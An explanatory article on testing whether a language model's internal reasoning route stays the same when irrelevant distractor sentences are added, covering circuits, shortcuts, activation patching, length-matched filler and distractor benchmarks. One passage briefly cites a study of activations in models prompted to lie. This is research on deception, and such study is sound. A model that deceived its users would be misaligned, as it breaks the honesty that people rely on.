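# Testing whether a language model's internal reasoning stays the same when irrelevant context is added

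## What a reasoning route is, and why a correct answer does not reveal it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. Most evaluations of language models compare the output with an answer key. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations that produce the output by recording the numbers inside a model while it runs, changing some of them, and observing what happens to the output. This lets them investigate whether a model that answers a question correctly computes the answer in the same way after someone adds an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. An answer key can't settle this, because the model may answer correctly both times.

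A model's internal reasoning route, or route for short, is the chain of internal computations that causes the model to produce its answer to a prompt. A route can be a sensible sequence of steps or a crude trick. Irrelevant context, or a distractor, is text added to a prompt without changing the question or its correct answer.

### From prompt to answer inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine which token comes next. To produce longer text, the model appends that token to the prompt and runs again.

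The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate. If h is the stream as a layer receives it, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer first computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Because both operations are additions, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and everything earlier layers have contributed, so a researcher can examine one contribution at a time.

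The two terms in those formulas correspond to the two kinds of component. Attn(h) is the combined output of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each token before it, then copies a weighted blend of their information into the current token's stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the stream at one position using only the information already there. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" into the stream at "Bridge", and an MLP block combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. MLP blocks also often retrieve facts that the model stored during training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

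Now take a prompt short enough to follow by hand:

> Mira lives in Kenya. The capital of the country where Mira lives is

Working out the answer, Nairobi, takes two facts: Mira lives in Kenya, and Kenya's capital is Nairobi. A question whose answer requires combining two facts is a two-hop question, and the item that links them, here Kenya, is the bridge entity. In many two-hop questions, both facts come from training. For example, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) uses "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires a model to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono when the prompt states neither link. In the Mira question, the first fact has to come from the prompt, because no model has learned in training where this Mira lives. The second has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

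The expected route is Mira, Kenya, Nairobi. At the token "Kenya", an attention head might copy in the information that Mira lives there. When the question mentions Mira again, another head could find the matching token and copy "Kenya" to the end of the prompt, where an MLP block could turn "Kenya" and "capital" into a high score for "Nairobi". A real model may spread this work over many more components.

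To describe such parts, researchers look for a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. Li and Subramani give the two usual criteria in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Removing the circuit should degrade performance (necessity), and the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour (sufficiency).

A circuit differs slightly from a route in that it is a set of parts, often compiled over many prompts, and the same parts can do different things on different prompts. For example, one attention head could fetch Mira's country on one prompt and the only country available on another. Different heads could also carry out the same steps. Barez and colleagues make the related point that, during training, a capability can remain stable while the components that implement it change. Anyone who reports a changed route therefore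 has to say whether the steps changed or only the parts that perform them.

### Two ways to reach Nairobi

A model could answer the Mira question more easily by ignoring Mira, finding a country in the prompt, and naming its capital. This is a shortcut, a way to the right answer that skips a step the question was meant to require. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a chance to exploit a shortcut when it can answer correctly from only part of the query. The Mira prompt allows a shortcut by this criterion, since "Kenya" and "capital" are enough to answer it.

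Both routes give Nairobi. If the prompts keep the same form and only the names change, both routes also give Oslo for Tomas in Norway and Tokyo for Aiko in Japan. Even a thousand correct answers to such questions would not show which route produced them.

The problem also arises outside language models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the networks apart, but a recording from a single interior unit can. The Mira problem concerns one model on two prompts rather than two separate networks, but in both cases the output is not evidence for either mechanism over the other, because both predict the same output.

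Adding a distractor breaks the tie, at least partly:

> Mira lives in Kenya. Jonas once visited Peru. The capital of the country where Mira lives is

The correct answer is still Nairobi, and the expected route still leads there. But the rule "name the capital of the country in the prompt" no longer picks out one country, so a model that relied on it might answer Lima. A model that was already looking up Mira's country might keep doing so and answer Nairobi.

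The answer might also stay correct while the route changes. A model has to represent who goes with which country when the prompt contains two people and two countries, but not when it contains one of each. Researchers call this task binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, note that binding arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind. Adding the irrelevant sentence about Jonas may therefore force a model to switch from the shortcut to the expected route, so a change of route is not in itself a fault.

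A model's reasoning route can also change while its answer stays the same. Suppose a model looks up Mira's country when the prompt is short, but takes the first country mentioned when the prompt is longer. It still answers Nairobi because Kenya comes first. If the sentence about Jonas came first, the same rule would give Lima.

A model may have more than one sound route to the same answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to retrieve an item from its context. It can use the item's position in the list, the word that the item belongs with, or a direct pointer to the item itself. In the Mira example, the first method looks up the country in clause one, and the second looks up the country that goes with Mira. Either can be part of a competent answer, and they give different results only when something disturbs the order or the pairing.

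### Why the evidence has to be causal

The usual tool for finding Kenya inside the model is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as "the country is Kenya", from the model's activations, the numbers that its components produce during a run. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that predicts the property, but the model may not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends them only for generating hypotheses.

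In an intervention, researchers change an activation and observe the result. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of editing a model's apparent representation of "these" from plural to singular. If "apple" then becomes more likely than "apples" as the next word, the model was using that representation. Activation patching, the main technique of this kind, replaces the activation with one from another run of the model.

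In the Mira example, even a successful intervention can fail to show which route the model used. Replacing the model's representation of Kenya with one of Peru should switch the answer to Lima on either route, because the expected route and the shortcut both pass through the country. A more informative intervention targets the step on which they differ. For example, one could replace the representation of "Mira" in the question with that of a name that appears nowhere else in the prompt. The score for Nairobi should then fall if the model uses the expected route, because it has no one to look up, but should hardly change if it uses the shortcut.

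However, a null result does not prove that the model wasn't using the removed information. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may not change its behaviour.

### Four outcomes

Comparing a prompt that contains a distractor with the same prompt without it shows whether the answer changed and whether the route changed. The table gives possible explanations for each combination, using a model that answers Nairobi without the distractor.

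| | Route unchanged | Route changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer unchanged** (Nairobi, Nairobi) | The model looks up Mira's country both times, or takes the first country mentioned both times. The distractor left the computation alone. | The model used the only country available, then had to look up Mira's. Or it looked up Mira's, then fell back on the first country mentioned. Accuracy records no difference. |
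| **Answer changed** (Nairobi, Lima) | The model takes the most recently mentioned country both times. The distractor exposed a weakness that was already there. | The model looked up Mira's country, then switched to the most recently mentioned one. The distractor displaced a sound route. |

An unchanged route isn't necessarily a good one, since a model can apply a bad rule consistently. In the bottom row, both models give the same wrong answer, Lima, for different reasons. One never had the intended skill on this question, while the other had it but lost it when Jonas appeared. A developer would presumably treat these errors differently, because the first model has to learn the lookup and the second has to keep using it in a longer prompt.

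The top right cell is the one that an accuracy score misses altogether, and it includes both good and bad changes of route. Telling them apart requires knowing both the original route and the new one, so measuring only how much they differ is not enough.

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. Because components add their outputs to a shared stream, two routes can run at once and both raise the score for Nairobi. A distractor may then change how much each route contributes without switching either one off. Sameness of route is therefore a matter of degree, and any line between "unchanged" and "changed" depends on how finely one measures.

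### What can stay the same

A model's answer, its written reasoning and its internal computation can each stay the same when someone adds a distractor. Ordinary accuracy tests cover the answer. The written reasoning is the explanation that many models produce before they answer. The internal computation can vary independently of both. A model might write "Mira lives in Kenya, and the capital of Kenya is Nairobi" for both prompts, even though it selected Kenya by looking up Mira in one case and by taking the first country mentioned in the other. It might also add a sentence dismissing Jonas as irrelevant while the computation that selects Kenya stays the same. The written reasoning can still affect the computation, because once a model has written "Kenya", that word is part of the input to its next step, and part of the route then depends on the written text.

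Accuracy tests are easy to run, but they cover only the prompts someone thought to write, so there is a case for also testing the model's internal computation. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes measuring how consistent a model's circuit is across inputs as a way to assess the model. Part of its argument concerns the parity problem, in which the model must say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A model that learned a different algorithm for each string length would fail past some length, because its capacity is finite. By analogy, a model that needs a new route for each kind of irrelevant context should eventually meet a kind for which it has none. The analogy is imperfect because changing routes can also make a model more reliable, as it does in the Mira example when the model switches from "the only country" to "Mira's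 country".

However, evaluators can do much of this work by testing only the model's behaviour. For example, moving Jonas to the front of the prompt exposes the first-country rule. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues for behavioural tests that go beyond a performance score, with internal analysis as a complement that investigates how a model implements a pattern those tests have found. Internal analysis also takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, and it requires access to a model's activations, which companies often do not give. The stability of the internal computation is therefore worth testing separately only if someone can measure it reliably and evaluators learn something from the result that they would not learn from a better set of prompts.

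## Writing matched prompts with and without irrelevant context

A test of route stability compares a model's computation on the same question with and without a distractor. If the two prompts differ in any other way, that difference could have caused any change in the computation. Some differences are hard to avoid, since even a harmless sentence added before the question makes the prompt longer and moves the question to later token positions.

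### Three versions of each question

Researchers can deal with this by writing a third prompt, in which neutral filler of the same length takes the distractor's place:

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Distractor-free | Mira lives in Kenya. The capital of the country where Mira lives is |
| Neutral filler | Mira lives in Kenya. It rained again yesterday. The capital of the country where Mira lives is |
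| Distractor | Mira lives in Kenya. Jonas once visited Peru. The capital of the country where Mira lives is |

The filler sentence names no person or country, so it has nothing the model could confuse with Mira or Kenya. Both added sentences have four words, but they should also have the same number of tokens, and some tokenizers may split "Jonas" in two. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of chat histories, matched its replacement text to the original by word count. This lets the same prompts be used with many models but leaves small differences in token count. When studying a model's internals, it is safer to count tokens with that model's own tokenizer.

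Let M be some measurement, such as the probability that the model gives to "Nairobi". Then

M(distractor) − M(distractor-free) = [M(filler) − M(distractor-free)] + [M(distractor) − M(filler)]

The left bracket is the effect of adding any text, and the right bracket is the effect of the distractor's content. If the probability of "Nairobi" is 0.90 with no added text, 0.85 with the filler and 0.60 with Jonas, then content accounts for 0.25 of the 0.30 drop. Without the filler prompt, researchers would attribute the whole drop to distraction. Distances between routes don't add up this way, but researchers can still test whether the distractor changes the route more than the filler does. The filler prompt also makes patching easier, because each token of the question is at the same position as in the distractor prompt.

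Prompt length affects internal measurements. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception in language models, scored the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by their rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions they span. Over 20 geographical facts, the score was 0.160 for prompts that asked for honest answers and 0.238 for longer prompts that asked for lies. Padding the honest prompts to the same length with repeated "Note:" tokens raised their score to 0.179. Length therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent difference between honesty and lying.

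Studies of whether length alone harms accuracy have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they used different filler. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports drops of up to 20% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 17% for Mistral-7B-Instruct after adding 30,000 space tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, instead used visible text and had five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context. With random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% accurate even at 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models held up similarly at the shorter lengths tested, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

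Whitespace may be harmful because it is unusual input. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. Liu also tried masking, which hides the filler from attention but keeps the gap in position numbers. In the retrieval task, masking lowered the same model's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did not lower it when visible. Liu attributes the drop to long positional gaps that were absent from the model's training. Ordinary visible text is therefore the better control, at least for small models on retrieval. This is less clear for reasoning tasks, where Liu did not test visible filler beyond about 4,000 tokens.

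Filler can also improve accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. One explanation is that extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute. Filler is safer before the question, because attention heads only draw on earlier tokens and so the model can't use those positions to process the question. Using two or three kinds of filler also makes sense, because if they give different results, at least one of them isn't neutral.

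### Checking that the distractor is irrelevant

Some added sentences don't count as distractors. For example, "Mira lives in Peru" contradicts the fact that the question depends on, so Nairobi is no longer the only defensible answer.

In Liu's experiments, replacing the neutral text with statements of the same form as the evidence cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But some of those statements gave a different code for the same river as the evidence. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate when no statement contradicted the evidence and 25% to 52% accurate when at least one did. The number of extra statements about other things (up to five) explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the models' loss. The drop in accuracy is therefore mostly due to contradictory evidence, which is not a distractor in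 the sense used here.

A distractor can also be unsuitable because it clarifies the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". After an added sentence about the main language of Russia, they shifted to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence doesn't contain the answer, but it makes clear that the question is about literal languages. In a route test, that clarification alone could change the computation.

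Researchers have used three methods to check that added context is irrelevant: by hand, with another model, and by construction. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, checked by hand for GSM-IC, a set of school maths problems with one sentence added to each. They confirmed that every added sentence was acceptable English and left the solution unchanged. One of their examples still adds a fact about a father's age that makes him 14 when his daughter was born. This doesn't affect the answer, but a model might reasonably check whether the problem contains a mistake.

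Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used a model as the checker in *Lost in the Noise*. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, includes "hard negatives", texts that resemble the question but don't help answer it. For the hard negatives they generated, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the text altered the question, then whether it stated or implied the answer. This filter removed 2.7% of the data. A model can run such checks on thousands of items, but it may miss the kind of hint in the Argentina example.

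Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, made the check unnecessary for their benchmark, GSM-DC. A program builds a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow points to a quantity that depends on the one before it. The program picks out the path that leads to the answer, then adds more quantities as distractors. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never back, so nothing on the path depends on a distractor. The program then turns the arrows into sentences and shuffles them.

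In one GSM-DC problem, Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets. A distractor defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of these three quantities, so it includes every quantity on the solution path, but a solver can still ignore it. The graph also records the correct steps, which helps anyone who wants to state an expected route.

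With any method, an easy extra test is to remove the needed fact and keep the distractor, as in "Jonas once visited Peru. The capital of the country where Mira lives is". If the model favours Nairobi more than it does when the filler replaces the distractor, the distractor is leaking information. *NanoKnow* (2026), which studies a small open model called nanochat, includes a distractor-only condition of this kind.

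### Kind, number, length and position

Distractors differ in how closely they resemble what the model needs. These four sentences are equally long in words:

| Kind of text | Example | What could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | It rained again yesterday. | Little besides length and position |
| Same topic | Capital cities attract visitors. | More text about capitals, but no second country |
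| Same form as the needed fact | Jonas lives in Peru. | A second pairing of person and country |
| Competing answer | Jonas really likes Lima. | A wrong answer that the model could copy |

"Jonas once visited Peru" falls between the second and third rows because it names a person and a country but links them differently. In a two-hop question, a same-form distractor can also be a whole competing chain of facts.

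Some studies have compared kinds of irrelevant context at a fixed length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept the context at 300 records (about 20,000 tokens), only one of which held the answer. The others ranged from unrelated filler to records of people who shared the target's surname, and this choice affected accuracy. *MUDDLE* (2026) compared on-topic documents with random documents of equal length. The on-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy slightly more than the random ones, which left it near the level without distractors.

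Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer, so the two effects are easy to confuse. In *NanoKnow*, nanochat's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 0.447 with one distractor to 0.378 with four, but the three additional snippets also added 600 words. A better design gives every prompt the same number of slots. With four slots, the first prompt could have four filler sentences, the next could have three fillers and one distractor, and so on up to four distractors. Each prompt should also keep the distractors from the previous one. Otherwise, a change might come from a more confusing distractor rather than from the number of distractors.

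Distractors can be short. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) placed 1 to 300 tokens of irrelevant text before factual prompts and found that the effect on the correct answer's score levelled off at around 50 tokens. Short prompts also take less compute to analyse internally. When the same study moved the distractor to after the query, or between the query's subject and the relation asked about, the correct answer's score fell by a similar amount. The position of the needed fact may matter more, since nanochat was most accurate when the text containing the answer was closest to the question. For the Mira question, it is worth putting Jonas both before and after Mira to detect the first-country rule, with the filler moved to match.

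Everything else should stay the same, including instructions, worked examples, answer format and sampling settings. Names and countries should swap roles across the test set, so that in some prompts Peru is Mira's country and Kenya is the distractor. Otherwise, a model that is better at recalling Nairobi than Lima could look resistant to distraction. Each question should also come with several distractors of the same kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd sentence.

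### How much distractors change answers

GSM-IC is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed how much the scoring rule matters. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to write out its steps, solved 95% of the 100 original problems. It solved 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence, but it solved every version tried for only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on-topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. Shi and colleagues did not test length-matched filler, although comparing on-topic and off-topic sentences partly makes up for this.

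GSM-DC varies the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every written step correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The share of correct final answers stayed relatively high, so some solutions reached the correct answer despite incorrect steps. Yang and colleagues report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent for Grok-3-Beta of about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The raw percentages are a better guide to step accuracy, because the larger exponent can't hold over the whole range. Starting from 57% errors with one distractor, it would predict more than 200% with fifteen. The raw percentages also include some effect of length, since fifteen extra statements make a problem much longer and GSM-DC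 has no comparison version with filler in their place.

NoisyBench adds one of three kinds of irrelevant context to prompts from 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chat histories and 48.0 with hard negatives. The much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the largest reported drop, about 80% with hard negatives. That drop is in the harmonic mean of its 11 scores, which a single score near zero lowers sharply. The ordinary average of the same scores fell by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

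Lee and colleagues also sorted their question–distractor pairs by similarity. As similarity rose, the models used more tokens for written reasoning and became less accurate. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so distractor length probably doesn't explain the extra reasoning. Lee and colleagues think the models treated similar text as potentially useful. However, the comparison pools all three kinds of distractor, and hard negatives presumably make up most of the high-similarity pairs. Those pairs may differ from the rest in other ways too.

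Similar distractors aren't always worse. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) introduces CogLoadBench, which varies five "load factors" while keeping the problem the same. Two of the factors vary irrelevant context, through the number of irrelevant problems in the prompt and their similarity to the target problem. The other three give the model a second task, scramble the order of the statements, or replace an explicit detail with one that the model has to infer. These three can greatly reduce accuracy (scrambling statements across problems cut maths accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%), but they change the task rather than add irrelevant text.

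The benchmark has maths problems, five-step chains of facts, and analogies that follow a hidden rule. Adding 49 irrelevant problems as distractors lowered average accuracy across five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters from 89.3% to 75.3% in maths and from 93.3% to 78.6% on chains. Adding 19 lowered it from 75.5% to 38.3% on analogies. Making the distractors more similar, without changing their number, cut accuracy from 87.8% to 79.7% in maths and from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies, but raised it from 93.8% to 97.8% on chains. Gupta and colleagues point out that the names in a chain question already identify the right chain, whereas each distractor in an analogy adds another rule that the model might apply.

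CogLoadBench also shows why internal measurements need the filler prompt. Gupta and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the higher-load version of a problem from 30 features of the model's activations. Its AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 1.000 for telling many distractors from few, but prompt length alone also scored 1.000. The classifier could therefore have been detecting length, even though none of its features was an explicit token count. The result for similarity is more informative because the classifier scored 0.924 while prompt length did no better than chance (0.488).

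For newer and larger models, the size of the drop depends heavily on the text. The table gives examples, including tests on legal contracts (CUAD) and scientific papers (QASPER) by Gupta and colleagues, who scored answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. The last two rows come from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026).

| Model | Task | Added text | Score without | Score with |
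|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CUAD | 49 random contract passages | 68.5 | 40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CUAD | 49 random contract passages | 78.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 | QASPER | 6 unrelated papers | 50.6 | 37.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | QASPER | 6 unrelated papers | 42.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG (questions over several documents) | Hard negatives | 84.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Hard negatives | 87.7 | 83.2 |
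| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 10,000 tokens of invented words | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 10,000 tokens of invented words | 80.2 | 80.5 |

The newest models in the table were tested with meaningless text, whereas the large drops come from tasks in which the model had to find evidence among similar material. The table therefore doesn't establish steady progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and we can't infer from it how GPT-5.5 would do with 49 extra contract passages. Zhang and colleagues also ran their models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and found that more reasoning partly reduced the instability.

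Their main finding is that a model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when added text raises its accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. Gains and losses cancel in the average change, the mean of Δᵢ, so they also measure instability, the mean of |Δᵢ|. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points, while its instability reached 4.9 points after a correction for random variation in its answers. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by 53.2 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

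### Choosing which questions to analyse

Questions that the model answers correctly in both conditions should form one group, and questions on which its answer changes should form another. In the first group, the model's internal reasoning can change without affecting its accuracy score. In the second, activations near the output would differ anyway because the answers differ. If the groups were averaged together, a few changed answers could make the reasoning look unstable even if it stayed the same on all the other questions.

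Keeping only questions that the model answers correctly both with and without the distractor biases the result towards stability, because it favours easy questions and removes those on which the distractor did most harm. It may also favour shortcuts, since a model using the first-country rule will answer correctly every time if Mira always comes first. Results from this group may therefore understate how often routes change across all questions.

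Flips from right to wrong have the opposite bias, because they over-represent questions the model was already unsure about. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and the distractor has no effect. If a researcher runs each prompt once and keeps the questions answered correctly without the distractor, the model will still get 30% of them wrong with it. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) uses such a measure, the "distraction rate", which is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong when irrelevant context is added. It reports this rate separately for different levels of baseline accuracy, which makes the bias easier to see but doesn't remove it. GSM-IC has a milder version of the same bias, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved.

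Cases where adding irrelevant context changes the model's answer from wrong to right are easy to discard because they don't look like distraction. But leaving them out makes irrelevant text look purely harmful, and Zhang and colleagues found that gains often offset losses. These cases need a separate check that the added text is really irrelevant, because a distractor that hints at the answer would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

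Repeated runs help with all of these groups. Researchers can sample each prompt many times, use half of the answers to sort the questions, and take their measurements from the other half. When Zhang and colleagues separated their samples this way, the link between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of the change fell from strong to modest (a rank correlation of 0.21). They also found that the questions that changed were almost entirely different from model to model, so researchers have to sort the questions again for each model.

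The sorting should also include the filler prompt, because if a question's answer flips with "It rained again yesterday" as well as with Jonas, the flip is not evidence of distraction by Jonas. It is also best to finalize the list of questions before seeing the results that matter. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* chose 300 candidate cases before looking at any length-matched outcome, and 264 of them gave usable results. Reporting the number of candidates, the number of usable results and the size of each group lets readers judge how much the selection could have shaped the finding.

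## Stating the expected route and removing shortcuts in multi-step questions

Matched prompts let a tester compare a model's computation with and without a distractor, but the tester also has to decide what to look for. Some activations will differ between any two prompts, and someone who looks at the differences first can nearly always find an explanation that fits them. It is therefore best to write down, before measuring anything, which intermediate result the model is expected to use to reach the answer and how the answer should change if that result changes.

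For the Mira question, the intermediate result is Kenya. One prediction is that replacing the model's representation of Kenya with one of Norway (an interchange test) will change the answer from Nairobi to Oslo. The only-country shortcut would pass this test too, so the statement also needs a prediction about what happens when an unknown name replaces Mira's. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by labelling and grouping the internal features they were studying before measuring the effect of changing them.

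### Why two-hop questions suit this test

A two-hop question has a subject e₁, a bridge entity e₂ and an answer e₃, linked by relations r₁ and r₂ so that e₂ = r₁(e₁) and e₃ = r₂(e₂). In the earlier question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", r₁ is "performer", r₂ is "spouse" and e₂ is John Lennon.

A two-hop question allows a definite prediction because the bridge entity is a single named thing, and a different bridge entity should lead to a different, known answer. By contrast, a model can add three numbers in several orders, each with its own intermediate total, so the tester can't predict a single intermediate total. With a two-hop question, the tester can also ask about each hop separately to check that the model knows both facts.

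A model can have two facts and still fail to combine them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on 20 two-hop chains. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions about either hop alone, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first phrasing. Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap. The models typically erred by giving the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that they took the first step and stopped. A test of route stability on models this small therefore needs many more candidate questions than it will use.

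### Four kinds of shortcut

A correct answer to a two-hop question is evidence that the model took the expected route only if it had no easier way to get the answer. Yang and colleagues defined a shortcut as a chance to answer from only part of the query. In their example, the prompt is about the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and it ends with "hosted in the country of". The expected route goes from Johansson to 1984 to the United States. The table shows how a model could skip the year. It also includes word matching, which applies when the prompt contains documents to read.

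| Shortcut | How it works | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | The model finds a sentence in the prompt that shares words with the question and copies the answer from it. | Add a sentence with the same words and a different answer. |
| Subject and answer seen together | "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear in the same training text, so the model links them directly. | Search training text for both names. |
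| Relation-to-answer guess | "Hosted in the country of" often comes before "United States". | Remove the subject and see whether the model still gives the same answer. |
| Answer type | The question calls for a country, and the model picks the only one in the prompt or one of a few possible answers. | Include several candidates of the same type, and avoid small answer sets such as blood types. |

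The Mira question avoids the second shortcut because Mira is an invented person, but it allows the fourth whenever Kenya is the only country in the prompt.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, gave an early demonstration that a model can answer some multi-step questions by matching words. They studied HotpotQA, a dataset that pairs each question with ten Wikipedia articles, two containing the needed facts and eight distractors. One question is about the title that the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father won in a 1992 vote by the IFFHS, a football organisation. The expected route is to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel and then find his title. But only one article mentioned a 1992 IFFHS vote, so a model could match those words and copy "World's Best Goalkeeper" without working out who the father was. Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 randomly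 chosen bridge questions, which are meant to be answered through an intermediate entity such as the father.

To test whether models used this shortcut, they copied the article that contained the answer and altered each copy. The copies had a false answer ("World's Best Defender") and an unrelated name in place of the bridge entity, so they matched the words of the question without answering it. They replaced distractor articles, which kept the total at ten. With four copies per answer article, a standard model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. Training on similar examples raised it to 37.65%.

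Word matching may not explain the whole drop. The score of a second model, which Jiang and Bansal designed to work in two hops, also fell, from 47.68% to 34.71%. This model may still have matched words some of the time, but a near-copy of the right article could also disrupt a model that was looking for the bridge entity. Both models were recurrent networks trained for this dataset, so the percentages are weak evidence about current language models. The altered article is still a useful distractor because it makes one particular shortcut fail without changing the correct answer.

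### What remains after filtering

When both facts come from training, the model may have learned the answer to the whole question directly. Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude such cases. They filtered the questions in four steps:

1. They chose relations whose combination rarely comes up in ordinary text. They left out names that give away the bridge entity, such as "University of Washington", and questions that another well-known fact also answers. The Johansson question fails here, because she was born in the United States as well.
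2. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. This cut about 100,000 test cases to 7,232.
3. For each model, they removed questions that it answered correctly without the subject, for example with "the person" in place of a name.
4. They removed responses in which the model listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge entity first.

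The document search is only an approximation, because most companies don't publish their training data. Yang and colleagues also checked co-occurrence with Google Search, and the results for certain kinds of question were still strong.

They ran the same kind of search on Compositional Celebrities, an earlier two-hop dataset. For 85.30% of its 8,693 questions, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document in a single public collection. Removing those questions left 1,278, none of them among the 468 about the capital of a celebrity's country. A model could have learned the shortcut from a shared document but may still have answered by the expected route, so 85.30% is the share of questions at risk. Invented people, as in the Mira question, are probably a better choice for testing capitals.

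With SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues measured latent composability. This is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, without writing out the bridge entity, among those for which it knows both facts. They tested 41 models, including two of the leading models of 2024:

| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity is a country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 5.7% | 6.7% |
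| All questions | 7.6% | 8.4% |

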